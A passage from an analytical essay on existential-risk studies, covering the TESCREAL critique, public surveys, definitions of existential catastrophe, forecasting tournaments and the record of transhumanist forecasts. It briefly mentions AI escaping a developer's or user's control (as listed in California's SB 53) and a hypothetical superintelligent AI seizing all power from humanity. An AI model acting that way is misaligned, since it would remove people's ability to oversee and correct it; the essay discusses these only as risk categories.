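The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who wrote the history of the field with Beard, make a broader accusation. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym "TESCREAL" while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for the site. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. "Rationalism" here means the online community around LessWrong, and "cosmism" is a modern movement whose followers hope to spread intelligence through the universe.

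Their 2024 paper tries to explain why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at practically any intellectual task (*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded). Gebru and Torres trace the goal to ideals that they think descend from Anglo-American eugenics. They also argue, in an abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, that engineers can properly test a system for safety if it has a specific application, but not if it is undefined. This is a serious engineering argument, and it does not depend on their history being right.

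Their historical case relies on the movements' shared origins and on the same people and donors appearing in several of them. Much of this is easy to confirm. Julian Huxley was president of the Eugenics Society, and Yudkowsky has been prominent among transhumanists, rationalists and people worried about AI. Two founders of the AI company DeepMind met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference on the singularity.

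Bostrom's 2002 paper also contains a traditional eugenic worry. Among the possible causes of a crunch he listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that intellectually talented people might have fewer children than others. He added that IQ scores had in fact been rising, and that human evolution was probably too slow for the effect to matter. The passage is evidence of eugenic influence, but he gave the worry little weight.

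Eugenic origins, like religious ones, do not show what people now believe or whether they are right. States that practised eugenics sterilised people against their will, whereas the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ leaves decisions about enhancement to the individual. This difference is important, but many free choices could still lead society to think less of disabled people.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. One test is whether it helps predict what people want. Ray Kurzweil and Yudkowsky are both transhumanists who expect machines that surpass human intelligence to transform the world, but Kurzweil looks forward to such machines, while Yudkowsky wants to stop companies from building them. The label therefore does not predict whether someone wants to build AGI soon, which is a large part of what Gebru and Torres use it to explain. They could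 fairly answer that people on both sides believe AGI will decide humanity's future, and that this shared belief has drawn money and talent towards AGI.

### Gleiberman on effective altruism

In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". Gleiberman argues that transhumanists' early enthusiasm for technology made them look like cranks, so some of them began to present their aims as a way to save lives, and later to prevent disasters. In this account, effective altruism then attracted donors with cheap, uncontroversial measures such as malaria nets, and introduced the most committed donors to AI and the far future.

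One piece of evidence is a 2002 strategy document in which James Hughes urged transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make enhancement technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed. This shows that a leading transhumanist wanted the movement to have wider appeal. But Hughes was a democratic transhumanist who cared about equality, so he probably meant what he recommended. He also wrote the document several years before effective altruism existed.

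Gleiberman has better evidence that the two movements share people and goals. Toby Ord wrote about the reversal test with Bostrom in 2006 and three years later helped found Giving What We Can, one of the first effective-altruist organisations. In 2018 Nate Soares, who led Yudkowsky's institute, wrote that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping us out. That is very close to Bostrom's view of permanent stagnation.

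The Trojan horse metaphor also implies that the work on poverty served as cover, which is hard to reconcile with the amount of that work. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that effective altruists most often recommend, has directed well over a billion dollars to health and poverty programmes. A simpler explanation is that people who wanted to help as many others as possible became convinced that future people count too. Transhumanists did much of the convincing, so Gleiberman is right about their influence even if nobody planned a deception.

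Gleiberman also examines grants from Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, including about $8.3 million for research on ageing, $3 million for a laboratory that maps brains, and $30 million for OpenAI in 2017. Gleiberman argues that such grants speed up the technologies they are meant to make safe, and that OpenAI's ChatGPT set off a race to build larger models. That would be a good reason to criticise the OpenAI grant, whatever its motive. The grants are less convincing as evidence of a transhumanist motive, because many ordinary medical donors would also pay for research on ageing or the brain.

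### How unusual the values are

Cremer and Kemp consider the techno-utopian outlook unrepresentative of humanity. For transhumanism, they cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association. About 90% were men, and the median age was between 30 and 33. The survey shows that the association's members were an unusual group, but not how many other people shared their views. Cremer and Kemp say that nobody knows how much of the wider population would accept transhumanism's premises.

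As evidence that utilitarianism is unrepresentative, they cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. But in the same survey only about 26% chose deontology, which emphasises duties and rights, and 18% chose virtue ethics, so by this standard every major moral theory is unrepresentative.

The table gives some results from the Pew Research Center's public surveys on particular technologies, with undecided people left out. The last row shows the median across 20 countries and territories.

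| Place and year of survey | Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 | Would you want treatment that let you live to at least 120? | 38% | 56% |
| United States, 2021 | Would brain chips that help people process information be good for society? | 13% | 56% |
| United States, 2021 | Would gene editing that greatly cuts a baby's risk of serious disease be good for society? | 30% | 30% |
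| 20 places, 2019–20 | Is it appropriate to edit a baby's genes for higher intelligence? | 14% | 82% |

These figures support Cremer and Kemp. People were much more willing to prevent disease than to raise intelligence, and the enhancements that transhumanists value most got the least support. These opinions may not be settled, though. In 2013, 68% of Americans thought that most other people would want to live to 120, so some may have hesitated to admit wanting it themselves. In 2021, about four in ten were unsure whether gene editing for health would be good for society. Philosophers were more evenly divided in a 2020 survey, where 45% said they would choose immortality and 41% said they would not.

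People can reject enhancement and still care about a long future. In 2019 the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare peace, a disaster that kills most of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought the difference between the two disasters was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller disaster. When the researchers added that humanity would have a very long and extremely good future if it survived, about three quarters thought so. The future they described was happy and peaceful but not explicitly posthuman. Many people therefore seem to accept something like longtermism once they assume the future will be good, though their answers depend heavily on how researchers frame the question.

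In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% wanted fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, so its wording may have influenced the answers. Still, the result suggests that the public is at least as cautious as the researchers whom Cremer and Kemp criticise, although many respondents may be willing to accept the technology once it is safe.

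An unpopular value may be right. People who opposed slavery were once a small minority almost everywhere. Cremer and Kemp accept that popularity does not settle whether the three pillars are correct. They object that it is risky for a small group to use a single contested outlook to steer decisions that affect everyone. This objection is much stronger against government policy than against research, since people may study whatever future they like but need some agreement before they commit others to it. Bostrom expects that most of the world's population would come to favour reducing existential risk after reasonable deliberation. That is very plausible for extinction, but the surveys give little reason to expect the same agreement that a permanent end to human enhancement would be a catastrophe.

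## The view that catastrophe can be studied without those values

People who have no wish to become posthuman also want to avoid dying in a nuclear war, which suggests that someone could study catastrophe without sharing the hopes of the field's transhumanist founders. Toby Ord tries to make this possible by leaving the good future undefined, so that later generations can decide what it is. Cremer and Kemp want to study risks separately from the question of which futures are good. Forecasters and legislators define catastrophe by things they can count, such as deaths.

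### Ord's undefined potential

Ord's *The precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Bostrom had tied the idea to technological maturity, but Ord's definition leaves open what that potential is. Humanity could lose it by dying out, by never recovering from a collapse of civilisation, or by ending up in a permanent dystopia. In a 2019 talk, Ord gave the example of "a world in chains", ruled by a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow.

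Ord wants humanity to reach "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, before working out what its potential is. People could then hold a "Long Reflection" on which future would be best before trying to bring it about. Ord told Fitch in an interview about the book that this reflection could last for centuries and that anyone who wished could join in. They would have to decide, for instance, whether all humans should keep certain qualities or be free to change in different directions over millions of years. Ord therefore treats radical enhancement as a choice for people to make once they are safe.

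This approach is attractive because people can cooperate before they agree on values. A transhumanist and a Catholic bishop want different futures, but an engineered pandemic that killed everyone would prevent both.

Cremer and Kemp object that researchers cannot identify threats to humanity's potential without first defining it. Ord asks humanity to reach safety before the Long Reflection, but people could not tell whether they were safe without knowing which outcomes count as existential catastrophes, and that depends on what humanity's potential is. Cremer and Kemp accept that some cases are easy. Almost everyone would want to avoid extinction, and an asteroid strike could remove many plausibly good futures at once. Slower technological progress is a harder case, because a transhumanist may see it as a threat to humanity's potential while someone else sees it as protection.

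Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers several ways to make "potential" precise. One defines it as the value of the best future that is still possible. By this definition, a worldwide dictatorship that people have a 1% chance of overthrowing would not reduce humanity's potential, since the best future is still possible, yet Greaves thinks it should count as an existential catastrophe. Another defines potential as how well things would go on average if humanity acted as well as it could. This definition also excludes permanent tyranny, because it assumes that people act well, and the trouble with tyranny is that they won't.

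Greaves concludes that "potential" works best if it means expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by probability. But estimating that requires some idea of how good the various futures would be, a question Ord wanted to settle later. A rough idea may be enough to assess extinction, but not to assess outcomes that some people would welcome.

### Values behind neutral wording

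Cremer and Kemp also argue that neutral wording can hide a researcher's values. Readers who dislike Bostrom's transhumanism can see where it enters his definition and reject it. Ord's definition looks neutral, but the last chapter of his book dwells on space settlement and transhumanist hopes. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books noted Ord's interest in "possible experiences and modes of thought beyond our present understanding".

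This is weak evidence about the definition, since an author can describe one attractive future without ruling out others. Ord's verdicts on particular outcomes are better evidence. He counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp ask why people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. Part of the answer requires no unusual values. Ord says farming can support a hundred times as many people on the same land, so losing it would kill most of the people now alive, which would be a global catastrophe. But to explain why the survivors' descendants would still be living in a catastrophe ten thousand years later, Ord needs a view about what their lives lack.

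Ord also warns of "desired dystopias", in which people choose a bad future for themselves, for example by giving up all further technological progress. He argues that this would ensure that natural disasters destroy us. Yet he puts the natural risk at no more than about 1 in 10,000 per century, and at that rate humanity would last a million years on average. Cremer and Kemp add that people could perhaps protect themselves from asteroids and supervolcanoes without developing every other dangerous technology. Many people would be content with a million years of ordinary human life, so calling that future a dystopia requires more than a neutral idea of potential.

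The best defence of Ord's approach is Bostrom's argument for keeping options open in case our values are mistaken. Cremer and Kemp reply that only valuable options are worth keeping, so someone still has to judge which options are valuable. Protecting one option also often means giving up another. Worldwide surveillance, for instance, might stop terrorists from releasing a plague but could make a free society less likely.

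The defence still holds for outcomes that would end people's ability to reconsider. The dead cannot reflect on their values, and people living under a regime that punishes dissent cannot do so freely. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, which discusses whether to prolong civilisation when its future might be bad, also argues that people can use an option later only if they are able and willing to, and that the inhabitants of a dystopia are unlikely to be either. Moral uncertainty therefore gives people with very different values a reason to prevent both extinction and permanent tyranny.

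### Four separate inquiries

Cremer and Kemp would rather divide up the work than look for one definition that suits everyone. They propose four inquiries:

- extinction ethics, which asks whether human extinction would be bad and why
- existential ethics, which asks which forms of society and which futures are better, and so what should count as an existential risk
- the study of catastrophic risks, which asks what causes global catastrophes and how likely they are
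- the study of extinction risks, which asks what could contribute to human extinction, including lesser catastrophes, and how likely extinction is.

Cremer and Kemp would leave most of the ethics to philosophers, but they see the study of risks as better suited to scientific methods. They don't think scientists have to wait for philosophers to finish before studying those risks.

Some researchers already study catastrophe without drawing on transhumanist values. In a chapter of Beard and Hobson's anthology, Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole compare the locations of active volcanoes with those of manufacturing centres and transport routes that the world relies on. They argue that even a fairly small eruption near one of these could do harm worldwide, a claim readers can check without having any opinion about posthumans.

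The misreporting of Ord's best-known estimate shows why the separation matters. He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. According to Cremer and Kemp, the media have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, although it also includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia. The mistake makes extinction sound more likely than Ord thinks it is. It also hides the fact that his total depends on a value judgement about which societies are dystopias. Readers who disagree with that judgement should adjust the total, but they cannot tell by how much. Separate estimates for each outcome would solve that problem.

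Ord said that his estimate rested largely on his beliefs about engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence and unknown dangers, and that he did not expect every reader to reach the same figure. Breaking the number into parts would clarify what he was estimating but would not strengthen the evidence behind it.

Separating the study of catastrophe from values is less helpful when someone has to decide what to do. *Beyond Existential Risk (2026)* describes a hypothetical strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural diversity and make society permanently more authoritarian, which would make the future 5% less valuable. If a future without the government is worth 100 units, refusing it has an expected value of 99 units (0.99 × 100) and accepting it has a value of 95, so refusing is better despite the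 higher risk of extinction.

Risk analysts could in principle supply the 1% figure, but the 5% depends on how much freedom and diversity are worth. Cremer and Kemp recognise this problem and accept that people need to debate existential ethics to ensure measures against a risk are proportionate.

Greaves suggests a similar division of labour but keeps a broad, openly evaluative concept of existential catastrophe. People would use it to decide which events deserve attention, and researchers would then study those events in more neutral terms. For example, a concern about permanent tyranny might lead political scientists to study how a government could use AI to stay in power. Their findings would be useful even to people who disagreed about how bad such a government would be. But the concern would still have influenced the choice of question.

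### Counting deaths and damage

A definition based on countable outcomes lets people with different values check whether the same event has happened. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, used definitions of this kind. Its organisers asked "superforecasters" (people with a good record of short-term prediction) and experts on various dangers to estimate the chances of catastrophe and extinction.

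Lawmakers have set much lower thresholds. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines "catastrophic risk" for developers of the most powerful AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, instead groups dangers by how they arise.

| Source | What counts | What it leaves out |
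|---|---|---|
| Tournament, "catastrophe" | An event kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Slower disasters; permanent tyranny with few deaths |
| Tournament, "extinction" | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Any collapse or tyranny with more survivors than that |
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | A risk that a powerful AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Gradual harm; loss of freedom; disasters that don't involve AI |
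| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks of general-purpose AI | A single threshold at which harm becomes a catastrophe |

The word "catastrophe" covers very different amounts of harm here. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, or 16 million times the casualty threshold in SB 53. The law also applies only to certain conduct by an AI model, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists as expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, and escape from a developer's or user's control. These limits make sense in a law that regulates companies, but a scientist comparing the risks from AI and asteroids would need a different definition.

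The thresholds are clear but somewhat arbitrary. As *The Extinction Tournament* points out, the Black Death and Genghis Khan's armies each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades, so neither would count as a catastrophe under the tournament's five-year rule. Few people would find a disaster acceptable because the deaths took thirty years, so a forecast that uses this rule leaves out slow disasters that almost everyone cares about.

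According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Discussion did little to bring the groups' estimates closer. But both groups had answered the same questions, so they disagreed about what will happen, not about what would be bad. Confusing catastrophe with extinction can also be misleading, since the median superforecaster considered catastrophe nine times as likely.

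Despite its name, the tournament did not ask about existential catastrophe in Bostrom's or Ord's sense. An unbreakable dictatorship over ten billion people would not count as a catastrophe under either of its tests as long as it killed fewer than a billion of them in any five-year period. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives another example, in which a superintelligent AI takes all power from humanity but conserves our species, as we conserve giant pandas.

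Forecasters can include some of these outcomes by counting more than deaths. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, a later study, brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. The two groups' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI were about 20 percentage points apart. Both groups also forecast the probability of a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years: a major fall in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction. The median forecast was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics.

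Self-reported well-being would reveal a tyranny that made people miserable, but not one whose subjects were afraid to complain or had learned to be content. Researchers could also count how many people can vote out their government, criticise it or leave the country. These counts are factual too, but choosing them reflects the view that political freedom matters. This need not be a serious problem, because people can value political freedom without wanting to become posthuman. Cremer and Kemp suggest that the field could start by listing the dystopias that most moral theories would reject.

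Even by counting surviving humans, researchers cannot determine whether a catastrophe has happened. Suppose everyone freely chose to become posthuman, and *Homo sapiens* disappeared without anyone dying. A demographer could record the extinction, but people could still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. Greaves agrees with Bostrom that replacement by other intelligent beings need not be catastrophic, provided that they are also sentient, while someone who values humanity as it is might think it a terrible loss.

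### Reasons to prevent extinction

Much of the case for studying extinction does not depend on hopes for a posthuman future, because extinction would probably kill everyone alive. A programme that cut by a tenth of a percentage point the chance of a disaster killing all 8 billion people would save 8 million lives on average. That would be an excellent result even if future generations did not matter at all. But this argument is strong only if the risk is large enough to be reduced that much. Eliminating a one-in-a-billion chance of such a disaster would save eight people on average.

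The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why human extinction might be wrong: it would prevent huge numbers of people from being born, destroy rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or early death, and traumatise them. She assesses these under contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Someone who never exists cannot be wronged by not being created and so has no complaint. Finneron-Burns concludes that only the pain, early deaths and psychological trauma can make extinction wrong.

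In her view, causing extinction through a nuclear war would be deeply wrong, but there would be nothing wrong with humanity ending because everyone freely decided not to have children, if nobody suffered as a result. People who find that conclusion disturbing probably care about something besides harm to individuals.

Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too soon, even if humanity survives. Extinction seems special because nobody would outlive the people who die. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that this matters to people now, because much of what they do would lose its point if they knew that humanity would end soon after their own deaths. A scientist looking for a cure that will take fifty years to develop has a reason to care whether anyone will be alive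 then.

In his talk, Ord gives several other reasons why extinction would be bad. People alive today have inherited knowledge, institutions and works of art from about 10,000 generations, and extinction would betray the trust of those who passed them on. It would also show a terrible lack of patience, prudence and wisdom. And if there is no other intelligent life, it would remove the only beings who can understand the universe and deliberately make the future more just.

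Some of these arguments are easier to resist than others. It is unclear whether we can owe anything to the dead, who wanted many incompatible things. A duty to preserve what they built might also count against a posthuman future, if posthumans would lose interest in human traditions. But none of Ord's arguments depends on adding up the happiness of enormous numbers of posthumans. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral views give reasons to worry about extinction, but deny that these reasons also support strong longtermism.

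Some people do not think extinction would be bad in itself. Greaves notes that it may not seem so on a person-affecting view, or to someone who cares much more about preventing suffering than creating happiness. Others think animals would be better off without us. Ord once took comfort in the thought that humanity's destruction might not be bad at all. Most people with these views could still oppose a nuclear war because of what it would do to its victims.

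### What the public thinks about extinction

For a 2019 survey comparing extinction with a smaller disaster, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber questioned 2,507 people in samples of the British public, the American public and British students. People generally thought extinction needed to be prevented.

The researchers adapted the comparison from a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. The smaller disaster killed 80% of humanity. They counted participants as finding extinction uniquely bad if they thought the difference between 80% and 100% dead was greater than the difference between no disaster and 80% dead.

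Only about a quarter did so in the basic version, as we would expect if people were mainly counting deaths. In a world of 8 billion, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion people and the larger one kills 1.6 billion more, so the first difference is four times as large as the second.

Other participants judged altered versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. A third prompted participants to consider the long-term consequences. In each version, roughly 40 to 50% found extinction uniquely bad. The infertility version removes the immediate deaths, so its larger share suggests that those deaths had distracted people from the loss of everyone who would have come later.

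The promise of a very good future had a larger effect than any of these changes, raising the share to about three quarters. The researchers described a world without war, crime or sadness, which need not be posthuman, though a transhumanist such as David Pearce might fairly reply that people would need very different brains to never be sad.

The promise was unrealistic, because nobody can guarantee such a future. Participants may have accepted the researchers' description without believing that the real future will resemble it. The study is therefore better evidence of what people value under certain assumptions than of how much they would pay to reduce extinction risk today.

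A good future could also be much more ordinary. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live in freedom and peace on a restored Earth, or beyond it if they choose. Someone who hoped for this future and had no interest in enhancement could still think extinction far worse than a disaster from which humanity recovered.

Views about the future therefore affect priorities more than they affect whether extinction is worth preventing. For example, a government might be able to prevent only one of two pandemics, one with a 2% chance of killing 80% of humanity and the other with a 1% chance of killing everyone. The first would kill 128 million people on average and the second 80 million. A government that counts only the deaths of people now alive should prevent the first, while one that hopes for a long and good future may well choose the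 second.

People can also support the same policy for different reasons. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a conditional ban, was signed by secular AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and by religious figures such as Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. The statement lists extinction among its concerns, along with loss of freedom, dignity and control, so signatories did not have to agree on which outcome would be worst. They also did not have to agree on what people should do with a safe superintelligence. A friar who thinks fulfilment comes from God and a transhumanist who hopes to live for a thousand years would probably disagree strongly about that.

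## How transhumanist forecasts have fared

People can study catastrophic risks without sharing transhumanist hopes, but they still need some idea of how technology will develop, and transhumanists have been predicting that for decades.

A fair test of transhumanists' forecasting record needs predictions that have dates and are specific enough to be proven wrong. Someone other than the forecaster has to grade them, since people tend to grade themselves generously. The scores also have to be compared with those of other forecasters from the same period, because whether a 40% success rate is good depends on how hard the questions were.

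In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technologies they expected by 2000. According to Open Philanthropy, Richard Albright later assessed the list using the judgements of eight experts. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true on time, although about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Kahn and Wiener were respected mainstream futurologists, so a transhumanist who gets half of such predictions wrong has done no worse than they did.

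### Seven forecasts from 1995

In 1995 seven people from the extropian circle estimated when various technologies would arrive, including indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) introduced *Grading Extropian Predictions*, a retrospective that graded these estimates. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology, came last. He had expected working molecular assemblers, revived cryonics patients and uploaded minds by 2026, but none of these exists.

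Drexler has had successes too. In 1986, when hardly anyone else imagined a worldwide hypertext system, he predicted one within a decade, and the web arrived on schedule. His defenders add that if most of his 1995 list came true in the next thirty years, he would have been wrong only by a factor of two, which would be respectable for such strange predictions. But that defence relies on successes that haven't happened yet. A factor of two also matters a lot to anyone hoping to benefit. Someone aged 50 in 1995 who expected a treatment by age 80 would have to live to 110 if it took twice as long.

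The 1995 forecasts had dates, and an outsider graded them, but seven people are a small sample. It is also hard to say how much worse the extropians did than anyone else without answers to the same questions from ordinary engineers and doctors. Most sceptics would presumably have correctly answered "not by 2026" to nearly everything on Drexler's list.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

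Ray Kurzweil has made many more predictions that can be checked. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes everyday life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. In his own review of 147 predictions he had made since the 1990s, he counted 115 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct" (off by a year or two), for a combined success rate of 86%.

Independent graders have judged Kurzweil's predictions less favorably. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong reported that volunteers' verdicts on the predictions for 2009 were split roughly evenly between right and wrong, which he considered pretty good for forecasts made ten years ahead.

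Armstrong then repeated the exercise for 2019. He split Kurzweil's text into 105 statements and recruited volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. Thirty-four of them returned 3,078 ratings. About half of the ratings were "false" and 15% "weakly false", while about 24% were "true" or "weakly true". Five predictions were judged false by everyone who rated them. These mostly concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing sense of touch at a distance. The prediction rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The second most accurate was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded their every move, a prediction that was far from obvious in 1999.

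These scores depend heavily on the grader. One strict grader checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7% accurate. By the same standards, two other futurists, Michio Kaku and Patrick Dixon, scored 3% and 10%, so Kurzweil seems to be a fairly typical professional futurist. Some people with deep knowledge of a single industry did much better. The programmer Steve Yegge, for example, got about half right. But the grader chose Yegge because he already seemed to have a good record, so that comparison is biased.

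The difficulty of the forecasts also matters. One commenter on *Disappointment in the Future*, a 2008 post about Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009, thought that most of the accurate ones were technological trends anybody could have noticed. Forecasts can also come true for reasons the forecaster never considered. Kurzweil had said that most meetings and most teaching would be remote by 2019, which didn't happen until the COVID-19 pandemic made it temporarily true in 2020.

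Many of Kurzweil's errors may be errors of timing. Another commenter on Armstrong's first assessment noted that translation apps and glasses with live captions had become practical only in the last few years, and that Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware or biology. Kahn and Wiener's list shows a similar pattern. If Kurzweil was ten years too early, most of his 2019 predictions should be true by 2029, and if progress runs at half the speed he expected, by 2039. But Armstrong pointed out that most of the predictions, once true, stay true, so the score will probably rise with time even if Kurzweil had no special insight.

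### Length of life

Kurzweil's worst mistakes about biology concern life expectancy. In a 2001 essay he wrote that progress was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that "we will be adding more than a year every year within ten years". After that point, the average person's expected remaining years would increase as they aged.

The forecast's starting figure for annual gains in life expectancy was too high. Life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. By 2011 nothing like the predicted acceleration had happened. In 2016, fifteen years after the original forecast, Kurzweil expected it by about 2029, eighteen years later than he had first predicted.

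Since then, demographers have found that gains in life expectancy are slowing. In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied mortality from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. They found that life expectancy had generally risen more slowly since 1990 than before, especially after 2010. The team concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men in any generation were likely to reach 100 this century, unless medicine could markedly slow ageing itself.

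In 2025 José Andrade and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method, tracking lifespans by year of birth in 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, average lifespan rose by about five and a half months with each successive birth year. For those born between 1939 and 2000, they forecast gains of only about two and a half to three and a half months, and they did not expect any of these generations to live to 100 on average. More than half of the slowdown came from smaller reductions in early childhood deaths, which were already so rare that few were left to prevent.

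This is strong evidence against forecasts that simply extend past gains. It is much weaker evidence on whether medicine can stop ageing, because those gains came mainly from preventing infections, heart disease and deaths in childhood. A drug that slowed ageing would lengthen life in a new way, and statistics from a period without such a drug cannot show whether one is possible. Olshansky's own conclusion allows for that possibility.

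Laboratory results are more encouraging, though still far short of what transhumanists hoped for. In 2025 researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported that combining two existing drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, lengthened the lives of mice by around 30%. The mice also had fewer tumours and less inflammation in old age. These results support the claim that drugs can slow ageing in mammals, but no published trial has shown that any drug makes people live longer by slowing their ageing.

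### Artificial intelligence

Forecasts about AI have a long history of being too optimistic, whereas recent progress has surprised people by coming sooner than expected. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, thought a group of scientists could make significant progress on machine intelligence in a single summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines this prediction alongside Kurzweil's. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala) collects 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their dates looked much like those of non-experts and those of earlier predictions that had already failed.

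Recently most forecasters have made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so to a lesser degree. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months typically took six to eighteen.

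| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd, who expected more than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd, well above the average forecast | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| By the end of 2026, AI completes tasks that take people three hours, with 80% reliability | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
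| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |

Not all of Todd's forecasts were too cautious. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

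Most of these forecasters were not predicting anything distinctively transhumanist, so their errors do not directly confirm transhumanist forecasts. The errors do show that a sceptic who discounted every bold technological prediction because of the failures of the 1990s would have been badly wrong about AI. Some transhumanist dates now look much less eccentric. Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023, but he also said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived after 2030. AI systems now solve mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, though they do not yet surpass people at everything.

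Eighteen months is a short period, and benchmarks suit machines unusually well because people can check the answers quickly. This quick feedback may explain much of the contrast with ageing. Engineers can find out within days whether a change has improved a model, but doctors may have to wait decades to learn whether a treatment lengthens life, because more computing power doesn't speed up their patients' ageing.

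### Nordmann's "if and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects more to the way people argue from forecasts than to the forecasts' inaccuracy. In *If and Then* (2007), he describes a pattern in which a sentence begins with a technology that might be possible and ends with a consequence that requires action now, by which point the reader has forgotten that the technology was only a possibility.

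His clearest example concerns life extension. It is reasonable to say that if medicine could conquer ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But some enthusiasts go on to suggest that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in killing, which would follow only if the research were going to succeed. The World Transhumanist Association's argument that a week's delay costs a million lives has the same weakness.

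Nordmann compares this with warnings that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues. Those warnings lead people to ask whether the trend will continue and what could stop it, which keeps their attention on present conditions. He thinks discussions of enhancement usually skip these questions and tend to confuse what the laws of nature allow with what anyone can build. Since people have limited time for ethical concern, he argues, attention to remote possibilities takes attention away from technologies already changing their lives.

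Defenders of speculation reply that an unlikely outcome can still be worth preparing for if the stakes are high enough, as when people insure their houses against fire. This is right, but only if the conclusion takes the probability into account. Suppose a research programme has a 1% chance of giving a billion people ten more healthy years each. Its expected benefit is 0.01 × 10 × 1 billion, or 100 million healthy years. A rival programme is certain to give 50 million people one more healthy year each, or 50 million in total. The speculative programme is better at 1%, but if its chance of success is really 0.1%, its expected benefit is only 10 million healthy years, a fifth of the rival's.

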